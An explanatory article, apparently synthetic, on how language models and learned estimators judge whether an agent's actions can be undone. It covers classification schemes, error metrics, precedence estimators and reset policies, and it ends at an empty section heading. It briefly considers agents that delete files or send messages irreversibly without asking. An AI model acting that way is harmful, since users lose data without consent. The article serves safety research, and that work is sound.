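# How well language models judge whether an action can be undone, compared with learned estimators of reversibility

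## What it means for an action to be reversible

An action is reversible if somebody can undo it. Reversibility matters to developers of AI agents, programs in which a language model runs shell commands, calls software tools and sends messages on a person's behalf. An agent that knows which of its actions it can undo can take those without asking and request permission for the rest. Developers have two main ways to judge whether an action is reversible. They can describe it to a language model and ask for a label or a probability. Or they can use methods from control theory and reinforcement learning (the part of machine learning in which a program learns from trial and reward) to train an estimator on records of past behaviour, using the order in which situations occur or whether an agent returns to an earlier situation. Comparing the two requires a definition of "undo" precise enough to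 score answers against, and researchers use several.

Whether a command can be undone may depend on the situation in which it is run. Suppose an agent runs `rm notes.txt` in a folder under Git, a version-control program that stores past versions of the files a user commits to it. If Git tracks the file and nobody has edited it since the last commit, `git restore notes.txt` brings the text back. If the user has edited the file since then without staging or committing the changes, the same restore command brings back the last committed version without those edits. If Git doesn't track the file, no Git command can recover it, and the text is gone unless somebody kept a copy elsewhere.

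### State, policy, horizon

Those cases differed in their state, which is everything about the situation that affects whether the action can be undone, such as the contents of files, the rows of a database, or who has read a message. An action moves the world from one state to another. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, and a horizon is the number of steps, or the amount of time, the agent has to return to the earlier state.

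Whether an action counts as reversible depends on what we choose to include in the state. For example, using `git restore` to undo an edit brings back the file's earlier text but gives the file a new modification time. Most users will never notice this difference, but a build program that compares timestamps will detect it.

*There Is No Turning Back* (2021), a reinforcement-learning paper, turns these ingredients into a number. For an action *a* in a state *s*, its degree of reversibility within *K* steps is

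$$\phi_K(s,a)=\sup_{\pi}\;P_{\pi}\big(s\ \text{recurs within}\ K\ \text{steps}\mid s_t=s,\ a_t=a\big)$$

Here π is a policy, and "sup" gives the highest probability of return that any policy can reach. With no limit on the number of steps, a value of 1 means that the action is reversible, 0 means that it is irreversible, and anything between means that return depends on chance. The choice of *K* can change the answer. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes estimators with a fixed time window because a short window misses reversals that take many steps. For example, if an administrator needs two days to restore a backup, a check after an hour will find no recovery.

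The formula also helps to pull apart three questions that people run together when they ask whether an agent can undo something.

A recovery path is a sequence of actions that would put things right. One may exist for the untracked file, for example if the company makes a backup every night.

Whether an action is reversible depends on who has to undo it. If only an administrator can open the backup, the agent cannot restore from it, however capable it is. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, includes a physical example. In one task, a cube that slides off the table is lost because the robot arm cannot reach the floor. An otherwise identical version adds a padded shelf just below the table's edge. The cube leaves the table as often as before, but the arm can always recover it. A person standing in the room could pick it up in either version.

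Will the actor in fact follow it? An agent with full access to Git might forget about `git restore` and rewrite the notes from memory, badly. *There Is No Turning Back* covers this with a second quantity, the probability of return under one fixed policy, which can never exceed the probability under the best one:

$$\phi_{\pi,K}(s,a)\le\phi_K(s,a)$$

A log in which an agent never returns to an earlier state is weak evidence that return is impossible, because the agent may have had no reason to try.

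When outcomes depend on chance, saying that an agent "can get back" to the original state may mean that it might or that it is sure to. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) uses a distinction from automated planning. An action is weakly reversible if, from each of its possible outcomes, some favourable run of events leads back to the original state. It is strongly reversible if some policy gets back whatever happens. The paper then takes costs into account.

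Their example is a shopping agent with an item in its cart. Every step costs 1, except returning a shipped item, which costs 10. If the agent places the order and then wants to get back to the earlier state, it has to cancel the order, search for the item and add it to the cart again, which costs 3 if the item stays available. After shipping, it has to return the item instead of canceling, which brings the total to 12. But the item can become unavailable while the agent is adding it, which sends the agent back to the search, and this can happen any number of times. Assuming that an endlessly repeated attempt eventually succeeds, the agent is certain to get back, but the worst-case cost is unlimited. Undoing the earlier step of adding the item to the cart costs at most 1. Both actions are reversible, which is a good argument for asking what recovery costs as well as whether it is possible.

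### Restoration, compensation and irreversible loss

An action is reversible if a specified actor can restore the earlier state within a specified time, using the means it has. Compensation is a weaker form of recovery, in which a further action leads to an acceptable state without restoring the earlier one, such as a refund minus a fee. An action is irreversible when neither restoration nor compensation is possible.

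Two schemes for AI agents classify actions more finely. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five classes, R0 to R4, and suggest a policy for each. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use four classes to study how agents should respond when a user changes a request partway through. Their idea of compensation comes from the saga, a 1980s database technique that pairs the steps of a long transaction with actions that make up for them.

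| Waghmare and Sufi | Criterion for recovery | Suggested policy | Nearest class in Zhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | No change to the outside state | Act | Idempotent: reading a file, querying a database |
| R1, restorable | Prior state on record, the actor can write it back, no outsider has observed the change | Act, then notify | Reversible: creating a file, setting a flag |
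| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an accepted equivalent at a bounded, knowable cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Compensable: cancelling a ticket for a fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Needs a human, an outside process or unbounded effort | Ask every time | None |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, or destruction that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act alone | Irreversible: a settled payment, unique data deleted without a backup |

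Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for R1, exact restoration. There must be a full record of the prior state, made before the action or kept in an accessible history. The actor must have the authority to write that state back without another person's help. No outside party may have seen, received or acted on the change. An audit log can meet the first requirement without giving anyone the means to restore the state. In the shell example, the commit is the record and the agent's own access to the folder gives it the authority, so deleting the tracked file is R1, provided nobody outside has relied on the deletion. If the only copy of an untracked file is in the administrator's backup, deleting the file is R3. Zhai and colleagues have no class for that case, so a labeller would have to label it "compensable" or "irreversible".

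Zhai and colleagues use "idempotent" for actions that leave the world unchanged, and their examples all involve reading. The name is slightly unfortunate, because the word normally describes an action that changes nothing further when repeated. Deleting a file fits that definition but does change the world.

The schemes classify a sent email differently. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi classify a message meant for outsiders as R4 even if the sender can delete the stored copy, since the readers still know what it said. They don't raise an action's class for a side effect such as an automatic notification, but they concede that the line between intended messages and side effects needs clearer guidance. Each position fits some emails, because a correction can repair a wrong meeting time but not a leaked password. A language model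 that answers "compensable" for an email to a stranger would therefore be correct under the first scheme but would have missed an irreversible action under the second.

Similarly, whether returning an item reverses its purchase depends on whether the state includes the buyer's money. In the shopping example of Canonaco and colleagues, the expense of a return is a cost and not part of the state, so sending the item back counts as reversal. Under the five classes, a return that loses the buyer money would be R2 at best.

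Many authors warn against treating actions as more reversible than they are. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes an interface for agents that operate several applications. Its rollback screen marks the effects that the system cannot compensate for automatically, so that users don't assume everything is reversible. *POLAR* (2026), a scheme for blocking risky tool calls, describes the planning literature as having moved from treating reversibility as a yes-or-no property to treating it as a matter of degree. That seems right in theory, but a program that must either run a command or stop and ask still needs a threshold, and any threshold will produce mistakes in both directions.

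### Two kinds of error, and why accuracy hides one of them

Reduce the judgment to two labels, and a judge, whether a person or a model, can be wrong in two ways.

| | A recovery path exists | No recovery path works |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge answers "reversible"** | Correct | False assurance of recovery |
| **Judge answers "irreversible"** | False alarm of irreversibility | Correct |

A false alarm leads the agent to ask the user an unnecessary question or skip a useful step. With a false assurance, the user loses whatever the action destroyed and usually learns of it afterwards. Compensable actions don't fit clearly into the table. Calling them "irreversible" is a false alarm because a recovery path exists, but calling them "reversible" leaves out the fee. A test with only two labels should state which one it uses for these actions.

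Accuracy, the share of correct answers, counts both kinds of error equally and is badly misleading when one label is rare. If 30 of 1,000 actions are irreversible, a judge that always answers "reversible" scores 97% but misses all 30. A second judge that catches 27 of the 30 and wrongly flags 48 of the 970 reversible actions scores only 94.9%, so choosing by accuracy would favor the first judge.

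The second judge also has a weakness, since only 27 of its 75 warnings (36%) are justified. Even good detectors give a high share of false warnings when the events they detect are rare, and a user who gets about two false warnings for every real one may stop reading them.

The share of irreversible cases in published test sets is nowhere near 3%, and it varies widely. Waghmare and Sufi's registry, a list of 536 tools with draft labels, has 115 in class R4, so always answering "not R4" would match 78.5% of the labels. Without the 333 tools that have no effect on the outside state, the same answer would match only 43.3%. In Shaik and Venkataraman's dataset, 28.3% of the recorded transitions are irreversible failures, so always answering "not an irreversible failure" would match 71.7%. Zhai and colleagues ran each scenario with the share of harmless or exactly undoable tools set at 100%, 75%,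 50% and 25%. An accuracy of 80% could therefore be excellent on one of these test sets and nearly worthless on another, and none of them provides an estimate of how often a working agent does something irreversible.

Reporting error rates separately for each column of the table, actions with a recovery path and actions without one, avoids the problem. AUROC, a common summary for judges that give a score, also avoids it. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen irreversible action receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen reversible one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, whatever the proportion of irreversible actions.

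An agent that acts on a judge's scores needs them to be calibrated as well as correctly ranked. Scores are calibrated when stated confidence matches the share of judgments that prove right. If a judge gives 200 actions a 10% chance of being irreversible, about 20 of them should turn out to be irreversible. Suppose losing a file is 100 times as bad for the user as being interrupted. The agent should then ask whenever the chance of loss exceeds 1%, but this rule works only if about one in a hundred actions scored at 1% causes a loss. If one in ten does, the agent will lose files even when it follows the rule.

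A well-calibrated judge can still lack skill. A judge that assigns 3% to every action in the example above is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the user identify which 30 to worry about. Confidence near 0% or 100% also takes many trials to check. If 100 actions labelled "certainly reversible" all prove reversible, a failure rate of almost 3% is still consistent with that result at the usual 95% confidence level.

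Shaik and Venkataraman use the word in a related sense. Their safety filter takes control whenever the estimated chance of recovery falls below a threshold. They set the threshold from known failures to cap the probability of an unrecoverable action at a level the user picks. This can make a poorly calibrated score safe to use, as long as the failures that occur in practice resemble those used to set the threshold.

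### Where the true labels come from

All of these measures presuppose that somebody knows the right answer. Researchers take it from one of three places.

The most common source of reversibility labels is human judgment. People can consider things that logs don't record, such as whether a reader will have acted on a message. But they also disagree, sometimes because they assume different actors or side effects. One reviewer, a coauthor working with AI suggestions, matched Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels on only 75 of 148 tools. In reinforcement learning, the labels often come from a supervisor who looks at the states an agent has passed through. *When to Ask for Help* uses binary search to reduce the number of states the supervisor must check. Once an agent enters a state it can't escape, it stays stuck for the rest of the run, so the supervisor only needs to find where it got stuck. For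 a run of 1,000 steps, that takes about ten questions.

A simulator can provide labels without a supervisor because its dynamics are known and it can save and reload a state exactly. The "reset oracle" of Shaik and Venkataraman saves the complete state, runs recovery routines suited to the task, and then reloads the saved state so that the test changes nothing. It labels a state irreversible when the routines find no way back. They call the result a strict lower bound on irreversibility, but the count seems more likely to be too high, because each way back that the routines miss adds a false "irreversible" label. In some tasks the oracle relies on a proxy, such as whether the arm can reach a fallen object, which could err in either direction. It also tests for a return to the task's starting situations, which is less strict than restoring the state just before the action.

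Simulated tools provide weaker ground truth. In the benchmark of Zhai and colleagues, a booking is compensable because the designers annotated it that way, so the label is correct by definition but doesn't establish what a real airline would do.

The remaining way to judge reversibility is to carry out the action, carry out the undo, and compare the states before and after. Waghmare and Sufi did this for text files, Git, the SQLite database and drafts in three browsers. A successful test shows that a recovery path exists, at least under those conditions, but a failed one shows only that this particular route didn't work. The tester also has to decide what to compare. For Git, they checked the branch tip, the staging area, the working files and the markers of an unfinished merge, but not the reflog, Git's private record of where each branch has pointed. The method also can't test effects outside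 the test machine. Nobody can un-send a message to a stranger and check whether the stranger has forgotten it, so labels for disclosure still rest on human judgment.

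## Estimating reversibility from the order in which states occur

Labeling actions as reversible or not takes effort for every action, whether by reviewer, simulator or executed undo. An agent's log already records the order in which states occurred, which gives evidence of reversibility with no extra labeling. If one state nearly always comes before another, the step between them is probably hard to reverse.

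Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, explains the idea with a glass and a rubber ball. When a glass falls off a table and breaks, it is always on the table before it is in pieces on the floor. A dropped ball bounces back to roughly where it was, so if you pick one moment when it is high and one when it is low, each order occurs about half the time. A model called a precedence estimator learns to tell which of two states came first, and its confidence serves as a sign of irreversibility.

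### How the precedence estimator works

The method comes from *There Is No Turning Back*, which Ferret coauthored. It trains a neural network to recover the order of two shuffled observations taken from the same run of an agent, at most *w* steps apart. The true order serves as the label, so nobody has to say which actions are reversible. Training needs only records of the agent's runs, collected either beforehand or while the agent learns. The gap is limited to *w* steps because events far apart in time tend to be either trivial or impossible to order.

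The network has two identical branches, which turn each observation into a list of numbers. A further network reads both lists and outputs the probability that one observation came before the other. With enough data, this probability approaches a quantity called precedence:

$$\psi_{\pi,T}(s,s')=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{s_t=s,\;s_{t'}=s',\;t,t'<T}\big[\mathbf{1}_{t'>t}\big]$$

Here τ is a run that policy π produced, *T* is a limit on its length, and the bracket equals 1 when the visit to *s′* comes later. So ψ(*s*, *s′*) is the probability that *s′* comes after *s*, given that both occur in the run. For the glass, ψ(table, floor) is 1 and ψ(floor, table) is 0.

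An agent chooses actions, so the method also needs a score for an action *a* in a state *s*. It looks at the states *s′* that the action can lead to and averages their precedence with the arguments swapped:

$$\bar\phi_\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(s,a)}\big[\psi_\pi(s',s)\big]$$

The paper calls this the empirical reversibility of the action. With the two states swapped, the formula measures how often the old state occurs after the new one. An action that the agent always undoes scores about 0.5 rather than 1, because two states that alternate for a long time occur in either order equally often.

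The paper calls a transition irreversible if ψ(*s*, *s′*) exceeds a chosen threshold β. With β close to 1, only transitions that almost never reverse count as irreversible, while a lower β also includes those that are merely difficult to reverse. The paper also uses β for a different quantity, the minimum reversibility score. A minimum score of 0.2 corresponds to a maximum precedence of 0.8, because the probabilities of a pair's two possible orders add up to 1.

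The paper uses the estimate in two ways. Reversibility-aware exploration (RAE) subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward when a transition looks too hard to reverse, though the agent can still take such a step if the reward outweighs the penalty. Reversibility-aware control (RAC) rejects any proposed action whose estimated reversibility is below a threshold and samples from the policy again until an action passes. Because RAC must score an action before its result is known, it uses a second network trained on the first network's outputs.

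### A three-state example

Suppose a file can be in its folder (F), in the recycle bin (B) or gone (G). Deleting it moves it from F to B. From B, the user can restore it to F or empty the bin, which moves it to G for good. Two runs are on record:

- F, B, G
- F, B, F, B, G

The second run contains two visits to F and two to B, which makes four pairs. F comes first in three of them and B in one. Adding up both runs gives these counts:

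| Pair | First-named state earlier | Second-named state earlier | Precedence |
|---|---|---|---|
| F and B | 4 | 1 | ψ(F, B) = 0.8 |
| B and G | 3 | 0 | ψ(B, G) = 1 |
| F and G | 3 | 0 | ψ(F, G) = 1 |

The reversibility score is ψ(B, F) = 0.2 for deleting the file and ψ(G, B) = 0 for emptying the bin. The estimator ranks the two actions correctly without any information about what a recycle bin is. With a threshold of 0.9 on precedence, it flags only emptying the bin as irreversible. With a threshold of 0.7, it also flags deleting the file, which is a false alarm.

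*Learning to Undo* reverses the arguments in this formula, so that ψ(*s*, *s′*) becomes the probability that *s* comes after *s′*, but it keeps the original method for scoring actions. Taken literally, this combination gives deletion a reversibility of 0.8 and emptying the bin a reversibility of 1. The same passage's rule of thumb, that a precedence near 1 marks the step from *s* to *s′* as irreversible, makes sense only under the original definition.

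Suppose that the user restores a deleted file with probability *p* each time. A run with *n* deletions contains *n*(*n*+1)/2 pairs with F first and *n*(*n*−1)/2 with B first. Averaged over many runs, the score for deletion is *p*/(1+*p*). This gives 0.25 for a user who restores one file in three and 0.47 for one who restores nine in ten. If the user never restores anything, every run is F, B, G, and deletion scores 0, the same as emptying the bin. The bin works the same way in all three cases, so the scores differ only because of the user's habits.

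### What the theory guarantees

*There Is No Turning Back* proves that for every policy, state and action

$$\bar\phi_\pi(s,a)\ge\tfrac12\,\phi_\pi(s,a)$$

where φ with the subscript π is the probability that the agent gets back to *s* under that same policy. The factor of one half comes from the fact that a run which goes from *s* to *s′* and back contains one pair in each order. If the user restores one file in three, the theorem promises a score of at least 0.17 for deletion, and the actual score is 0.25.

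Whether the bound holds seems to depend on how the pairs are averaged. The printed definition averages over the pairs within each run and then over runs. In the recycle-bin example, with every run starting in F, this gives 0.09, below the bound of 0.17. Pooling the pairs from all runs gives 0.25, which satisfies the bound, and is probably closer to what the classifier learns from.

A low score therefore means that this policy rarely gets back. The theorem doesn't cover high scores, which can be badly misleading. Suppose a hundred people each start an essay from a blank page and five finish. In every run that contains both a blank page and a finished essay, the blank page comes first. So the action "erase the finished essay", which leads to a blank page, gets a reversibility score of 1, twice what a fully reversible action normally gets. The 95 people who never finished don't count, because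 precedence is calculated only from runs in which both states occur. The true chance of getting the essay back is about 5%, and perhaps less for a discouraged writer. A short window may keep such distant pairs out of the training data, but then the network has to score them without having trained on them.

The method is less likely to misjudge an action that truly cannot be undone. Once the bin is empty, state B never follows state G in any run, so with exact counts the score is 0 whatever the policy. The method can wrongly rate such an action as reversible only because of approximations, such as a network that generalizes badly or observations that leave out the part of the state that changed.

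The paper has a second result, which covers every possible policy. If the agent's own policy gives every action at least probability ρ in every state, then

$$\bar\phi_\pi(s,a)\ge\frac{\rho^K}{2}\,\phi_K(s,a)$$

where φ with the subscript *K* is the probability of return within *K* steps under the best policy. So a score low enough would prove that no policy has a good chance of undoing the action in *K* steps. The trouble is how low "low enough" is. The paper includes an example from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a warehouse keeper pushes boxes around but can't pull them. There, getting a box away from a wall and everything back in place takes at least 17 moves. For an agent that picks at random among four moves, a score would have to fall below about 3 in 100 billion before it ruled out such a reversal. No neural network estimates probabilities that finely. For long recovery paths the guarantee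 is true but useless in practice, and any success there has to come from the network generalizing from shorter ones.

### The arrow of time and the choice of policy

Dependence on the policy was already a concern with an earlier method. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) trains a network to give each state a number, *h*, that tends to increase over a run. The training maximizes the average increase in *h* from one step to the next, minus a penalty that stops *h* from growing without limit. Steps that go back and forth should leave *h* unchanged on average, while a step that is never reversed should raise it. The rise in *h* between two states then measures how hard it is to go back.

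With a penalty on the squared change at each step, this method agrees with pooled precedence on the recycle-bin example. If the user restores one file in three, *h* rises half as much on a deletion as on an emptying, and pooled precedence gives a gap of 0.75 − 0.25, also one half, between the two orders of F and B. A penalty on the size of *h* itself, which they also analyse, does worse here. Its solution depends only on where runs begin and end, so once the runs are long enough for every file to be gone, *h* rises equally on deletions and emptyings, however often the user restores files.

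Rahaman and colleagues consider data collected from a practitioner of *kintsugi*, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery. Broken vases come before whole ones in this data, so the learned arrow of time points the wrong way. The researchers call policies like this "demonic", after Maxwell's demon. Averaging over all possible policies would be ideal but isn't feasible, so they collect data with a random policy, reasoning that random actions are very unlikely to repair a vase.

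In a small grid world where the agent breaks any vase it walks into, *h* stayed flat while the agent moved and jumped by roughly the same amount each time a vase broke, so the network had in effect learned to count broken vases. In Sokoban, *h* rose sharply when the agent pushed a box against a wall and fell again when a box came away from a wall.

*There Is No Turning Back* argues that a random agent may never reach the interesting parts of a task, so it trains its estimator alongside the agent, relying on the agent's policy to change as it learns and to keep some randomness. Random behaviour can also make transitions that are merely difficult look irreversible. Rahaman and colleagues tested a car in a valley with friction and found that *h* was highest where the car sits still at the bottom. A randomly driven car does end up there, but trained agents can drive out, which is the goal in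 the usual version of the task. When the researchers removed the friction, *h* became nearly constant. That is correct for a system that runs equally well forwards and backwards, but it leaves the estimator with nothing to learn from.

The estimator also responds to anything else that changes in only one direction. When a clock was added to the state, *h* partly learned to track the clock, which made every step look slightly irreversible, although the jumps for broken vases mostly remained visible. Random noise did much less harm. Training on timestamped shell logs is likely to cause the same problem as the clock.

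The paper points out that two states can have the same *h* even if no path connects them. For example, if an agent must choose between two one-way doors, the rooms behind them could have the same *h* even though the agent can't get from one to the other.

*Time Reversal as Self-Supervision* (2018) uses reversed recordings to learn how to reach a finished state, such as a bottle with its cap on. A simulated agent starts in that state and disturbs the scene at random, and the method learns from the recording played backwards. This relies on the recorded steps being possible in reverse, which is what a precedence estimator is used to estimate.

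### When a low reversibility error proves nothing

The word "reversibility" also appears in research on latent action models, which learn from video without any record of the actions taken. Such a model looks at two frames, *a* and *b*, and produces a code *z* for the change between them. Some recent models train the code so that the change from *b* to *a* is the exact negative of the change from *a* to *b*, and report how far it falls short:

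$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{rev}}=\frac{\lVert z_{ba}+z_{ab}\rVert}{\lVert z_{ab}\rVert}$$

This error doesn't measure whether anybody can undo the action, and a video of a breaking glass could score 0. *Algebraic Consistency Alone Does Not Certify Temporal Structure in Latent Action Models* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a low error doesn't establish that the model has captured how events follow one another either, though researchers have read it that way. If the code for frames *a* and *b* has the form *g*(*b*) − *g*(*a*) for any function *g*, then swapping the frames flips its sign and the error is zero for every pair of inputs, including frames from unrelated videos.

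Wen and colleagues also tested this on five sets of video, from cooking to surgery. Training without the reversal rule reduced error from that of an untrained network by 83–97% as much as training with it. They then replaced the last frame of each video segment with another frame from the same recording, which removed the true order, and trained again with the rule. On the cooking videos, the reversibility error was 0.019 for the model trained on these scrambled segments, compared with 0.013 for a model trained with the rule on the real sequence and 0.100 for one trained without the rule on the real sequence. The model trained on scrambled segments had a lower error than the one trained without the rule on all five sets.

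The potential of Rahaman and colleagues has the same form, because it measures the step between two states as *h*(*s′*) − *h*(*s*). Swapping the states flips the sign whatever *h* the network has learned, so the flip doesn't test their method either. Their evidence is that the potential jumped when vases broke. A precedence classifier can be tested better, by measuring how often it orders new pairs of states correctly. If it is trained on pairs in scrambled order, it should do no better than chance.

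### Experiments with the precedence estimator

*There Is No Turning Back* tested both uses of the estimator on small simulated tasks. PPO, IMPALA, DQN and M-DQN in the table are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms.

| Task | Use of the estimator | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole: balance a pole on a moving cart, with the usual reward removed | Penalty, with PPO | None | Reached the maximum of 200 steps |
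| Turf: walk to a goal, by a stone path or across grass that spoils | Penalty, with PPO | PPO alone | Kept to the path, while PPO alone walked on the grass |
| Turf | Filter with a floor of 0.2, trained beforehand on random runs | PPO alone | Spoiled no grass at any point in training, but learned more slowly |
| Sokoban, 1,000 levels | Penalty, with IMPALA | IMPALA alone | Higher scores, and solved all the levels |
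| Cartpole with a limit of 50,000 steps | Filter on a random policy | DQN: 1,152 steps; M-DQN: 2,801 | 50,000 steps with a floor of 0.4, according to Ferret |

The most striking result is the last one, in which a randomly acting agent kept the pole upright for 50,000 steps using an estimator trained only on random runs that averaged 20 steps. But Cartpole suits the method unusually well. A pole that leans too far falls and ends the run, so "hard to reverse" and "about to fail" mean nearly the same thing. The result also depended heavily on the threshold. Across the range from 0.1 to 0.4, runs were much shorter at the low end.

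Ferret estimates that about half of the Sokoban levels require at least one irreversible action, for instance because a target lies next to a wall. An agent that solves virtually all of the levels must therefore be taking irreversible actions where it needs to, which favours penalizing such actions over filtering them out in tasks like this.

These experiments measure how well an agent performs with the estimator's help, which is only indirect evidence that the estimates are correct. For Sokoban, the paper says that the estimates match the true reversibility "with high accuracy", but it supports this with a plot of a single run. Ferret reports that about 1% of actions are irreversible, so an estimator that labeled every action reversible would be about 99% accurate. *When to Ask for Help* later used the penalty method as a baseline.

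### *Learning to Undo* and the value of an actual undo

*Learning to Undo* starts from several objections to the precedence classifier. The classifier can overfit to the behavior of the agent that produced its data, especially if that behavior varies little, and it has to use the same threshold for every state. Neither RAE nor RAC can help the agent recover from a bad action it has already taken.

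Its replacement is a simple count. Each time the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the program opens a record with a deadline *K* steps later. If the agent comes back to *s* in time, the record gets *y* = 1, and otherwise *y* = 0. The program keeps a running average for each state and action:

$$\Phi(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_\phi)\,\Phi(s,a)+\alpha_\phi\,y$$

The paper calls this precedence, but it measures return to an earlier state, which depends on the agent's policy just as precedence does. The program subtracts a penalty proportional to 1 − Φ from the reward. When an action turns out much worse than the agent estimated, the simulator also returns the agent to the state it was in before the action.

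The tests compared the method with Q-learning on two small tasks. Q-learning is a basic algorithm that keeps a table of how good each action is. In CliffWalking, an agent crosses a grid along the edge of a cliff, and if it falls, it loses 100 points and returns to the start. In Taxi, a driver picks up and drops off a passenger, and loses 10 points for an illegal pick-up or drop-off. Each figure is an average over 100,000 episodes.

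| Method | CliffWalking: reward | CliffWalking: falls | Taxi: reward | Taxi: illegal actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −399.8 | 2.209 | −1,652.9 | 110.2 |
| Penalty from Φ only | −427.5 | 2.378 | −1,686.1 | 111.8 |
| Rollback only | −174.9 | 0.004 | −551.8 | 0.033 |
| Full method | −179.8 | 0.004 | −567.1 | 0.069 |

The reversibility estimate on its own made the agent perform worse than plain Q-learning in both tasks, and adding it to rollback slightly lowered the rewards. The paper attributes this partly to the method penalizing harmless loops as if they were hazards. Another likely reason is that the mistake that loses the most reward in each task is reversible. After a fall the agent can walk back to where it was, and an illegal pick-up leaves the taxi where it stood, so even a perfect estimate of reversibility would not have flagged either mistake.

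The gains from rollback also look smaller once undone actions are penalized. The paper says that an undone step still counts toward the reward, but its averages only add up if undone steps carry no penalty. In Taxi, the full method took 698.65 steps per episode and undid 111.50 of them. Subtracting one point for each remaining step and 10 for each illegal action that was not undone, then adding 20 for each delivery, gives −567.09, exactly the published reward. Leaving out undone steps also reproduces the CliffWalking reward to within 0.01. The agent with rollback tried about as many bad actions as the agent without it, but the simulator cancelled them without penalty. If each undone action in Taxi had received the usual 10-point penalty, the reward would have been about −1,682, slightly worse than plain Q-learning. This assumes that nearly all the undone actions were illegal, as the paper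 describes them.

A free and perfect undo is realistic in a simulated grid, but the paper acknowledges that it can be hard to provide in real systems. An agent that has one hardly needs to estimate reversibility, because it can try an action and take it back.

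## Estimating reversibility from whether the agent can return

A precedence estimator scores an action as hard to undo if the agents it learned from never undid it, even if they could have. One remedy is to train a policy to go back and measure how often it succeeds. That policy's true success rate is a lower bound on how reversible the action is. In some studies the policy must return to the starting point, while in others it only has to reach somewhere safe.

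### Reset policies

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, wanted robots to practise a task without a person putting everything back after each attempt. Their method trains two policies. The forward policy earns reward for the task, such as pushing a puck to a target. The reset policy earns reward for getting close to the starting situation, for example with the puck back in its old place. Training goes as follows:

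1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. The program estimates how well the reset policy would do if the agent took that action. If the estimate is too low, the program cancels the action and hands control to the reset policy. This is an early abort. Otherwise the agent acts, and the forward policy learns from the result.
3. The reset policy gets a limited number of steps to bring the agent back, and learns from the attempt.
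4. If the last *N* attempts have all failed to reach an acceptable starting state, the program asks for a hard reset. With a real robot, a person would have to do this by hand.

The estimate in step 2 comes from the reset policy's value function, which predicts the total future reward that the reset policy would collect. The agent may take an action only if

$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)>Q_{\min}$$

so the range of permitted actions widens as the reset policy improves.

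Eysenbach and colleagues interpret a reset policy's value as the probability that the reset will succeed if the reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise. In their simulated robot tasks, however, the reward lies between 0 and 1 at every step and is discounted by 1% for each step of delay, so the total stays below 100. The usual threshold on this value was 10. A policy that is certain to get back in 69 steps, earning nothing on the way and the full reward at every step from then on, has a value of about 50. So does a policy with an even chance of getting back at once and no chance otherwise. A low value may therefore mean that recovery is slow rather than unlikely, so it is not a calibrated probability.

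The value function is a neural network, and its output may be badly wrong for states absent from its training data. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore train an ensemble of value functions, usually 20, with different random initial weights. They tried three rules for combining the values: the optimistic rule aborts only if all of them fall below the threshold, the realist rule aborts if their average does, and the pessimistic rule aborts if any one does. Their main robot experiments used the pessimistic rule.

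They tested the method on a gridworld (a small simulated map of squares) and on simulated robots. In two of the robot tasks, "cliff cheetah" and "cliff walker", the robot runs or walks along a cliff and can fall off.

| Task | Change | Effect on hard resets | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 | 78% fewer | No more steps needed to solve the task |
| Pusher | Full method instead of a reset after every episode | Half as many | Same final reward, somewhat slower learning |
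| Pusher | Raising the threshold to 80 | 33% fewer | Nearly the same reward |
| Pusher | Four reset attempts instead of one | 2.5 times fewer | Reward lower by less than 25% |
| Cliff cheetah | Full method instead of a reset after every episode | About ten times fewer | Substantially higher final reward |

These large savings don't establish that the value function is accurate. A hard reset follows when the reset policy has failed *N* times, which the researchers call a necessary but not sufficient condition for irreversibility. The count of hard resets therefore includes both states that were truly lost and states that the reset policy hadn't learned to leave. Part of the gain from extra attempts also comes simply from delay, because a permanently stuck agent now goes through four attempts before a hard reset. The researchers didn't carry out aborted actions to check whether the agent could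 have returned, so unnecessary aborts appear in the results only if they lower the reward.

### Weak reset policies and overconfident value functions

A low reset value can mean that there is no way back, or that there is one the reset policy hasn't found yet. In the second case, the program wrongly signals irreversibility.

In the recycle bin example, suppose a half-trained reset policy restores a deleted file three times in ten, the value is that probability, and the threshold is 0.4. The program then blocks every deletion, so the reset policy never gets to practise restoring files, and its success rate may stay at 0.3. Something like this seems to have happened in the gridworld of Eysenbach and colleagues. With high thresholds, agents that used the realist or pessimistic rule explored too little to solve the task, and only agents that used the optimistic rule explored efficiently. The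 rule made little difference for the simulated robots. The researchers suggest that a network may generalize better over continuous movements than a table does over separate squares, which would let a reset policy improve in places it hasn't visited.

The opposite error, judging that the agent can return when it can't, comes from extrapolation. A network trained mostly on states near the start can output too high a value for a state far away, and the program then lets the agent enter a state with no way back. When Eysenbach and colleagues used one value function instead of an ensemble, the agent failed to learn the pusher task and still needed many hard resets. They attribute most of the ensemble's benefit to less biased predictions in unfamiliar states. But they acknowledge that their method can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until the agent has entered it, or one like it, and needed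 a manual reset.

During training, the agent tends to correct its mistake about an action wrongly judged reversible after one reset, because it takes the action and gets stuck, but it can avoid an action wrongly judged irreversible indefinitely and never discover the error. The method also treats all hard resets as equally bad, though replacing a broken wine glass costs more than picking up a block that has slid out of reach.

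### Relative reachability

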